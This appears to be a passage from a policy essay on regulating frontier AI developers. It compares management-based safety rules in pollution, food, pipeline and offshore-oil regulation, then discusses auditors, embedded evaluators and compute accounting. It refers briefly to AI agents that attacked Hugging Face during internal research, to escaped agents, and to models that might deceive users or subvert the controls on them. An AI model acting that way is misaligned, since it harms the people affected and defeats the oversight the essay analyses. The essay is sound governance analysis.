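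The criteria from Schuett and colleagues also suggest which duties are ready to become rules. Reporting an escaped agent and giving notice before weakening a safeguard are clear actions that any developer can take, and their benefits don't depend on unsettled science. Schuett and colleagues say that governments can already specify what information developers must report about their models. They would keep requirements on preventing misuse more general, because the best techniques keep changing. For example, a standards body could set how well a model's safeguards must resist attempts to defeat them, without prescribing how to achieve this.

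Requirements can also move from detailed rules towards broader principles, as they did for American nuclear power plants. Regulators began this shift in the 1990s, after the accident at Three Mile Island had shown that the rules could not prevent every major accident and as the industry found them increasingly burdensome. These regulators had started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators have less expertise than the industry, so they have more reason to begin with principles and more to learn before they can replace them with detailed rules.

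They also need the legal power to do so. New York's new office can write rules as it learns, and may be able to demand more detail from developers without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services the much narrower power to accept equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, so the legislature will probably have to pass another law to tighten developers' other duties.

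## What management-based regulation achieved in other industries

The state laws that require AI developers to manage risk are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. But governments have imposed similar duties on factories, food processors, pipeline operators and oil companies for decades. The clearest gains came where harm was frequent enough to count. There is far less evidence on rare disasters, which are the main concern with frontier AI.

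### Pollution planning in 14 American states

In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturers to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, told plants to write a plan for using fewer of these chemicals, but set no emissions limit and required no particular equipment. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) points out that such a law doesn't have to make a firm carry out its plan.

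*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records that followed just over 31,000 plants over time to compare changes at plants in states that required planning with changes at plants in states that didn't. Plants that had to plan cut their total releases by more and were more likely to change their production so that it created less waste.

Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reports that plants under management-based laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* puts the reduction at 30 per cent, but adds that the difference had disappeared by the time the laws had been in force for six years.

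One possible reason is that the plants ran out of cheap improvements. Coglianese and Nash explain that looking for ways to both save money and reduce pollution takes time, so managers often don't bother until someone makes them. Once they find one, they usually adopt it willingly. A second round of planning at the same plant would then turn up fewer changes. Another possible reason is that plants in other states made the same changes a few years later. In that case, the laws brought the improvements forward, and the pollution avoided in the meantime was still a gain.

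The main weakness of the evidence is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution prevention plans, found that programmes that helped regulators monitor plants could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Total pounds are also a crude measure, because a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen. Even so, this is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do, because it covers thousands of plants and has a proper comparison group.

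A programme can easily be credited with improvements that would have happened anyway. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary programme for metal finishers that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1998. About 300 firms joined and showed reductions, but these were measured from 1992, and Jason Scott Johnston found that many of them had happened before the programme began. California's SB 53 creates a similar difficulty, since the major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks when the law made them compulsory.

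### Hazard plans for fruit juice

American rules require each meat and poultry plant to find and control the hazards in its own production line, using a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended HACCP to juice after contaminated juice caused several outbreaks of illness, the most important of which was an *E. coli* O157:H7 outbreak in 1996. The company responsible pleaded guilty to breaking food safety laws and agreed to pay a record $1.5 million fine, according to Buzby and Crutchfield, economists at the US Department of Agriculture. The FDA issued the final juice rule in 2001, and the last phase took effect in January 2004, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*.

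Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used official records of foodborne illness between 1998 and 2008 to estimate the rule's effect. They compared the change in illnesses from juice with the change in a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences, and estimated that the rule reduced illnesses by 462 to 508 a year. They also found that the benefits compared favourably with the estimated cost.

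There are two reasons for caution. Foodborne illnesses come in clusters, so a few large outbreaks can strongly affect the totals. The FDA had also proposed warning labels for juice in 1998, which could have reduced illness by changing what people bought. A comparison with other products can't easily separate that effect from the effect of hazard plans.

The juice rule requires processors to have a plan and also to reduce the most resistant relevant germ by a factor of 100,000, so it combines a management duty with a performance standard. The study measures their combined effect and doesn't show what a plan alone would have achieved.

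Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that HACCP failed in all three industries where the government first required it: seafood, juice, and meat and poultry. It also argues that HACCP was a useful tool for firms but created "massive amounts of paperwork" once it became compulsory. Minor and Parrett's results count against the claim of failure for juice, but they don't cover the other two industries.

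### Chemical plants

Two American rules require chemical plants to assess how a major accident could happen, write procedures to prevent one, and keep improving those procedures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted the first in 1992 to protect workers, and the EPA adopted the second in 1996 to protect people and the environment outside the plant.

Much less is known about what these rules achieved. Coglianese and Nash report that Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities and found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all affected accident and injury rates. This helps explain why some plants are safer than others, but it doesn't show how many accidents the rules prevented. That number is hard to estimate because both rules are federal, so there were no states without them to compare with, as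 there were in Bennear's study.

A participant at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe guessed that the EPA rule's paperwork took close to 100,000 hours of management time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. The estimate excludes any engineering work that followed. If the rule covered about as many facilities as Kleindorfer studied, managers spent less than seven hours a year on the paperwork at each facility. That is not much time for documents about an accident that could poison a neighbourhood, so some of the plans may have been perfunctory.

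### Gas pipelines since 2004

The evidence on pipelines is more detailed and less encouraging. Since 2004, American companies that run large gas transmission pipelines have had to keep an "integrity management" programme for every stretch that passes through a high-consequence area, roughly a place where a rupture could hurt many people. A company has to identify these stretches, work out what could make each one fail, rank the risks, inspect the pipe, repair defects and repeat the process.

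The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate pipelines, reviewed the rule's first ten years in *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015). It used accident records and interviews with seven operators and with federal and state inspectors. The table totals the study's annual figures for the decades before and after the rule. A significant incident is one that kills or hospitalizes someone or costs at least $50,000 in 1984 dollars.

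| All onshore gas transmission pipelines | 1994–2003 | 2004–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant incidents | 381 | 565 |
| Average yearly rate per 1,000 miles | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Deaths | 24 | 15 |
| Injuries | 84 | 104 |

The rate of significant incidents was nearly 50% higher after the rule than before it. However, the NTSB points out that the rate had been rising before 2004 and then levelled off. Price changes may also have pushed more incidents over the cost threshold for significant incidents.

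National totals are a poor test of the rule because only about 7 per cent of the mileage is in high-consequence areas. Those areas had 11 per cent of reported incidents between 2010 and 2013. Even if the rule had halved incidents there, the national total would have been only about 10 per cent lower than without it. The government didn't collect mileage for high-consequence areas until 2010, so nobody can calculate those areas' incident rate from before the rule.

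The NTSB concluded that the rule had kept failures from corrosion and from defective pipes or welds low, but found no evidence that incidents in high-consequence areas had declined overall. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *NTSB Study Seeks Changes to Gas Transmission Integrity Programs* (2015) reports that incidents in these areas from other causes increased between 2010 and 2013. The programmes were supposed to cover every threat, including careless digging and operating mistakes, but the NTSB found that much of the industry had concentrated on physical defects in pipes, which it had good tools to find.

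Companies also differed in how they used the freedom the rule gave them. The most productive inspection method sends an instrument through the pipe. Companies whose pipelines stay within one state used it less than interstate operators and relied more on "direct assessment", which looks only for corrosion. Pipelines under state regulation had a 27 per cent higher incident rate than those under federal regulation, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Changes needed to prevent catastrophic gas transmission line accidents* (2015). The choice of method may partly explain this, but the two groups also have different regulators and different pipes.

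Three accidents show in more detail how a management programme can fail:

- **Palm City, Florida, 2009.** The operator left the pipe that ruptured out of its programme because it had overlooked a nearby high school. It had inspected the pipe anyway, but with a tool that couldn't detect the kind of crack that caused the failure.
- **San Bruno, California, 2010.** The pipe was in the programme, but the company's records about it were incomplete and wrong, and it chose an inspection method that couldn't find defects in welded seams. The rupture and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes.
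- **Sissonville, West Virginia, 2012.** The law didn't require the company to include this pipe. Internal inspections had found corrosion in two neighbouring pipes that were in the programme, but the company didn't use that information to check the third.

San Bruno is the most worrying of these cases because Pacific Gas and Electric had a programme and reviewed it, as a management-based rule appears to require. The NTSB found that the reviews were superficial and led to no improvement, and that the state regulator had failed to notice the programme's faults.

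### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

In 1988, an accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 workers. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case and get the regulator to approve it. The safety case describes the installation, its main dangers, how the operator will prevent a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well) and what workers should do in an emergency. CSIS explains that this puts the burden on the company to prove it is dealing with safety, and helps a regulator that knows less than the industry about advanced technology.

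Norway was already moving in this direction when the Alexander Kielland platform sank in 1980 and killed 123 people. Norwegian operators also write plans for each platform, but they develop them with trade unions and the regulator and don't need formal approval. When a problem arises, the three groups normally agree on a solution without penalties.

The United States was slower. In the mid-1990s its regulator began encouraging companies to follow an industry standard for safety management. In 2006 it proposed a rule making safety programmes compulsory, but it did not complete the rule until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Companies must now assess their own risks and plan how to control them. Later additions brought in independent auditors and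 gave every employee the power to stop dangerous work.

Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, found that all three countries were moving towards a similar system of management duties, specific rules and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. This shows that regulators with long experience of the industry found management duties useful, but not that the duties made drilling safer. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, citing the same review, says it is too early to compare how well they work.

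### Why a quiet decade proves little

More time may not settle the question. The National Academies concluded in a 2018 study that the effect of safety rules on rare catastrophes is inherently hard to assess, and that the rules may reduce risk even if nobody can prove it from the data.

When disasters are rare, a decade without one is weak evidence that a safety rule works. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every 20 years, disasters happen independently, and a new rule is meant to halve the rate. If the rule does nothing, the chance of ten years without a disaster is e^(−10/20), or 61 per cent. If it works, the chance is e^(−10/40), or 78 per cent, which is only about 1.3 times as high. Regulators would need about 60 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all. Even with the rate halved, the chance of going that long without one is only 22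 per cent.

The pipeline deaths show the same problem in real data. They fell from 24 in the decade before the rule to 15 in the decade after it, but one more accident as deadly as San Bruno would have raised the second figure to 23.

People can easily misjudge how well safety rules work, both before and after a catastrophe. The National Academies note that many observers thought American offshore rules were working well until April 2010. Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion that month, President Obama had said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. After a catastrophe, people may conclude that the whole system has failed, although even a good system can't prevent every accident.

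Counting near misses partly solves this problem. If the imaginary industry has 100 near misses for every disaster, it has about five a year. A rule that halved them would reduce the ten-year total from about 50 to about 25, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. The National Academies recommend that regulators and firms work together to collect data on near misses. They warn that near misses may not be related closely enough to disasters to justify a legal limit, but think the data can still help a regulator see whether its rules are having an effect.

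### Why some firms improved and others did not

How well management-based regulation works depends largely on whether the safer choice also saves money. A manufacturer that uses fewer toxic chemicals has less to buy and less to dispose of, so a plan can pay for itself. Many participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought that the largest environmental improvements require big investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that requiring firms to plan could bring those about. Replacing miles of old pipe and delaying the release of a profitable AI model are both investments of that kind.

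Even when senior managers are sincere, their staff may not follow the system. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) studied Australian mining companies whose head offices had introduced company-wide safety systems. Some mines followed these systems only on paper. Where workers and site managers distrusted head office, they tended to treat the system as a way of shifting blame or creating paperwork. An inspector who read the documents at headquarters would have learned little about those mines.

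The threat of a penalty matters too. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme asked member companies to assess their accident risks, write emergency plans, train employees and talk to the surrounding community (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the toxic releases of members and non-members. They found no sign that the programme had made members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than the rest of the industry. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can enjoy the reputation of membership without doing the work. The trade association later required outside verification.

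Responsible Care was a private programme, so its results aren't direct evidence about laws. But they suggest that the duty to write a plan wasn't the only thing that made a difference in the 14 states. The clean-up of the Charles River in Boston supports this. Government set a public goal for water quality and tried to get managers to pay attention to it, and the river became much cleaner. Ray and Segerson, whose study Coglianese and Nash summarise, attribute much of the improvement to the inspections and enforcement that came with the goal.

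Management-based regulation also works best when regulators can tell a good plan from a bad one, as Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro note in *Regulating Agencies* (2020). In San Bruno, the state regulator couldn't or didn't. Regulators may also relax once a company promises to supervise itself. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports on a study by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short of facilities that committed to find and report their own violations to the EPA. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and regulators scrutinised them less. Reducing scrutiny is a sensible use of inspectors' time if the commitment is genuine, but it also gives careless companies a reason to make the same promise.

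Finally, some firms lack the staff to do the work. A multinational can hire specialists in risk assessment, while a small metal workshop may copy a plan from a consultant. The National Academies therefore advise regulators to check, before they choose this kind of rule, whether firms can carry it out and whether the regulator can enforce it. These checks add to Coglianese and Lazer's conditions about how varied firms are and how measurable their results are, because an industry can meet those conditions and still have a regulator too weak to enforce the rule.

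### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

The FDA once tried to go further and replace part of its review of products with an assessment of the company that made them. Medical software changes too often for the agency to review every version as it reviews a new implant, so in 2017 it began a pilot called Pre-Cert with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. The FDA would assess how well a company managed matters such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that did well could then release lower-risk software without prior review and get a faster review for the rest, while the FDA monitored how the products performed in use.

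The pilot ended in 2022. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and would need new legislation. The law required the agency to assess individual devices, so it could not rely on its appraisal of the company alone. The participants also had few suitable products to try the system on. As a result, the pilot never established whether companies with good appraisals make safer software.

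The legal obstacle need not rule out company-based regulation of AI, because a new law can give the regulator whatever power it needs, and most AI proposals would add supervision of the company where there is no product review to replace. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating AI developers as companies depends on outsiders being able to recognise a well-run developer, and the FDA spent five years on a similar task without showing that its appraisals predicted anything. A regulator should therefore be slow to exempt a developer's models from testing on the grounds that the company seems well managed.

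### Which results carry over to AI developers

The sizes of these measured effects do not predict how much similar rules would achieve for frontier AI. Bennear's 30 per cent is an average over thousands of plants that released known chemicals every day. The juice rule dealt with germs that scientists understood and processors already knew how to kill. AI developers have no equally reliable way to fix a model that might deceive its users, and they may not have anticipated the most serious danger.

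Researchers will also struggle to repeat Bennear's method. The few American frontier developers mostly do business in every state, so a California law changes how they behave everywhere, leaving no group of similar companies without the duty to compare them with. Researchers could compare each developer's conduct before and after a new requirement, such as Illinois's independent audits, but they would find it hard to separate the requirement's effects from those of changes in the technology.

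A regulator of ten AI developers could also study each one closely all year, whereas the NTSB counted 893 operators of natural gas transmission pipelines, far too many for inspectors to know well. Large developers can afford the specialists that small metal workshops lack. Both of the National Academies' conditions are easier to meet as a result, if the regulator can hire people who understand the technology.

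It is less clear whether the benefits would fade for AI as they did in the 14 states. If plants stopped improving because they had run out of cheap changes, AI developers may not run out in the same way, since each new model brings new risks for them to find. But they would have to repeat the review properly for every important model. SB 53's yearly framework review is too infrequent for that, so much depends on the risk assessments that developers summarise at each release.

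The pipeline accidents are probably the most useful guide, because they show weaknesses in the management process that aren't specific to pipelines. In Palm City and Sissonville, the dangerous pipe was outside the programme. An AI law can have the same gap if its compute threshold leaves out a capable model, as SB 53's threshold appears to do with some of Anthropic's models. The Sissonville company also had evidence of corrosion nearby and didn't act on it. A developer could make the same mistake if it found a dangerous ability in one model and didn't check a smaller one trained on similar data.

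Pipeline companies had good tools for finding corrosion and paid less attention to other threats. AI developers' best tests are for hacking and programming, so their frameworks may likewise neglect capabilities that are as dangerous but harder to test. A regulator could counter this by asking each developer to list the serious risks it has no good test for and explain what it does about them.

AI laboratories are in much the same position as the mines Gunningham and Sinclair studied. A policy team may write the published framework, but researchers decide each day which experiments to run and what access to give an agent. The attack on Hugging Face came out of this kind of work. Inspectors would therefore need to talk to the people who run experiments and look at records of what they did, because the framework shows only what management intended.

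Near misses matter more for AI than for any of these industries because AI has no long record of disasters to learn from. California would have to widen its definition of a reportable incident to collect reports of them. The state could also have a separate agency investigate accidents, as the NTSB is separate from the pipeline regulator. In its San Bruno investigation, the NTSB criticised the company, the state regulator and the checklist that state and federal inspectors used. An agency that had approved a developer's framework would find it much harder to investigate its own part in an accident as frankly.

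## Checking whether a developer has complied

The San Bruno pipeline's regulator missed the problems in the company's safety programme. An AI regulator could easily miss problems at a developer, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The evidence the regulator needs depends on whether the law targets capabilities, uses or management.

### What would prove a breach

Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that succeeds in more than 1 per cent of attempts at a certain hacking task, and a developer reports a rate of 0.5 per cent. An inspector has the model attempt the task 1,000 times and counts 25 successes. A model exactly at the limit would average 10 successes and would reach 25 by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such inspections, so this model is over the limit.

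That doesn't prove the developer lied, since it may have used weaker tools or given the model less time. To find out, the inspector needs the developer's original test logs and a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that both tests used the same model. If the law uses a compute threshold, the inspector needs records of which chips ran each job and for how long.

Under a use-based rule, a case usually starts with a complaint, and investigators then use logs to trace the harm to a particular account or decision. But rejected job applicants rarely know that software ranked their applications, so an inspector who waits for complaints will probably miss many breaches. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may also not keep any logs for investigators to use.

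Checking compliance with process-based rules requires the widest range of evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For a 2026 review, METR also saw Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey. Anthropic supplied all of this, so METR could check whether the material was consistent but not whether it was complete. An inspector with legal powers could go further by picking a recent model at random, asking the engineers who tested it to show what they ran, and comparing the test dates with the date of the release decision.

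### Having a procedure, following it and making it work

Suppose a developer promises that before every major release, outsiders will try to defeat its safeguards against chemical weapons requests. The published framework proves that the procedure exists. A contract, test records and a release decision dated after the tests would show that the developer followed it. Neither the framework nor these records would show that the safeguards stop anyone. Checking that requires new testers to try to break them.

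An auditor who checks only whether a developer carried out its risk assessment can miss weaknesses in the evidence. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether its models could automate research and development, and concluded that the resulting risk of catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. A staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

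METR reviewed Anthropic's next report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a developer and a well-informed evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a court will struggle to penalise the developer for ignoring it.

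Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a developer's safeguards work, but a weaker one to checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised, which takes access and persistence more than new science.

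### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to have their emissions measured every year by an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for two years at 233 plants chosen at random from 473.

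In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

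The experiment changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Also, an independent technician can repeat a smoke measurement, whereas two competent people can disagree about the quality of an AI developer's risk assessment. Still, the auditors already knew how to measure smoke correctly, and they did so once their income no longer depended on the plant.

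More checking doesn't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the extra visits, which were assigned at random, than when they chose where to go. The regulator also tended to reserve its penalties for extreme cases. An AI regulator should therefore combine some random checks, which a developer can't predict, with others that follow up tips and odd results.

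### Inspections and close supervision

Random inspections worked better in California's workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces (95 per cent confidence interval: about 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

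Few hazards in an AI laboratory are as visible as an unguarded saw in a factory, which an inspector can see and order the owner to fix. Banking is a closer comparison because bank examiners judge records, models and managers. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) makes use of how the US Federal Reserve divides its supervisors among 12 districts. The largest few banks in each district get extra attention, so a mid-sized bank in a district of small banks gets more attention than a similar bank in a district of much larger ones.

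Hirtle and colleagues matched banks that ranked near the top of their district, and so were supervised more closely, with similar banks elsewhere that did not. The closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had steadier earnings and suffered less in downturns, but grew as fast and were as profitable. Closer supervision was not assigned at random, so an unmeasured difference between the banks may explain part of this. The result is still encouraging for placing examiners inside AI developers, because the benefit came from people looking closely at individual firms under the same written rules.

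### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Early in the design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the system act at lower speeds. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that key FAA officials did not know about the change, and that some Boeing employees meant to represent the agency had failed to pass on concerns. In an internal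 survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA had delegated work this way for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation doesn't always fail. It probably has to continue in some form, because no agency can employ enough specialists to examine every part of an aircraft. It failed with Boeing because the people acting for the FAA depended on the company for their careers, and the FAA had too few staff to notice what they left out. MCAS also shows why AI developers should have to report changes they make after an assessment. An evaluation of an AI agent that can only read files is weak evidence of how the same agent will behave once its developer lets it run programs.

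### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, AI developers began bringing in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with nearly the same access as staff. Unlike Boeing's representatives, they are employed by a separate organization. Anthropic gave six people from METR almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

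OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
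| **What the developer can remove** | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| **Can the assessor disclose that removals affected its conclusions?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the arrangement. Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and OpenAI's internal use. METR's task is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.

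Critics think OpenAI has offered much less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

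The limit on conversations matters because employees know which tests their colleagues skipped. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which no law required, but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge.

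Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI had to approve the individual staff members, and it decides whether to grant further requests for access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own research and testing. The public would learn nothing from Transluce about a similar danger in an unreleased model, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings.

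### Who pays and who redacts

These arrangements avoid the most obvious fault of the Gujarat system. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for assessing how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

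But an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR's work is valuable largely because of what companies let it see, and every arrangement so far lets the developer choose a friendlier evaluator next time. This doesn't seem to have made METR timid, since it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once. It would still be unwise to rely on every evaluator having METR's reputation and funding.

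The developer's right to redact is a more immediate problem. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely in the November 2026 assessment, but removed most of the key evidence. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can read the estimate and its range, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

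Even a small difference between the public and private versions of a report can mislead readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to 2, and found out only because an outsider had seen both versions.

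The terms for outside reviews have improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing from it. METR's newer agreement includes no veto.

A law could go further by giving a regulator the unredacted report in confidence. Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold training methods from competitors, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator, since public bodies already handle companies' tax records. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register through which developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested each frontier model and what they know of its risks. They would face penalties for fraud or omissions.

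### The White House deadline

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

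So the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. This could be useful if they point out gaps, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging it later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

President Trump called the voluntary September accord behind these commitments "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. If Congress enacted them in their present form, with companies hiring their own auditors, it would reproduce the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Congress could instead charge developers a levy, have an agency assign auditors from an approved list, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. The list would be short at first because few organisations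 have the necessary skills.

### Compute accounting

Computing power is one of the few things about AI development that an auditor can count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a method for checking how a developer uses it, in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, the type of chip, the hours used, and the model or code involved.
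2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers. Idle chips have their own category.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its estimated error and short descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

The random sample takes little effort and is a fairly powerful check. If the company has put 10 per cent of its computing in the wrong category, a sample of 30 will include at least one misclassified project 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2 per cent is in the wrong category, the chance falls to 45 per cent. Someone still has to recognise the mistake from the project's description, which can be hard because the line between research that makes models safer and research that makes them more capable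 is often unclear.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak on its own to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor, though this figure does not come from a trial. That would be accurate enough to check the promise they have in mind, which is to shift computing away from making models more capable. In their example, the share of computing used for that purpose falls from 66 to 20 per cent, a change far larger than the error.

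The same error could be too large for enforcing a compute threshold. A company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, and 6 per cent of that is 7.6 × 10^25. An auditor could get the company's totals right to within 6 per cent and still miss a training run more than seven times the size of the EU's threshold. To enforce a threshold, the auditor also has to trace individual models through the logs.

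Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reporting. They suggest starting with the frontier framework under SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated law with stronger penalties.

### When a penalty deters

As with fraud, a penalty deters a profitable breach only if

p × F > G

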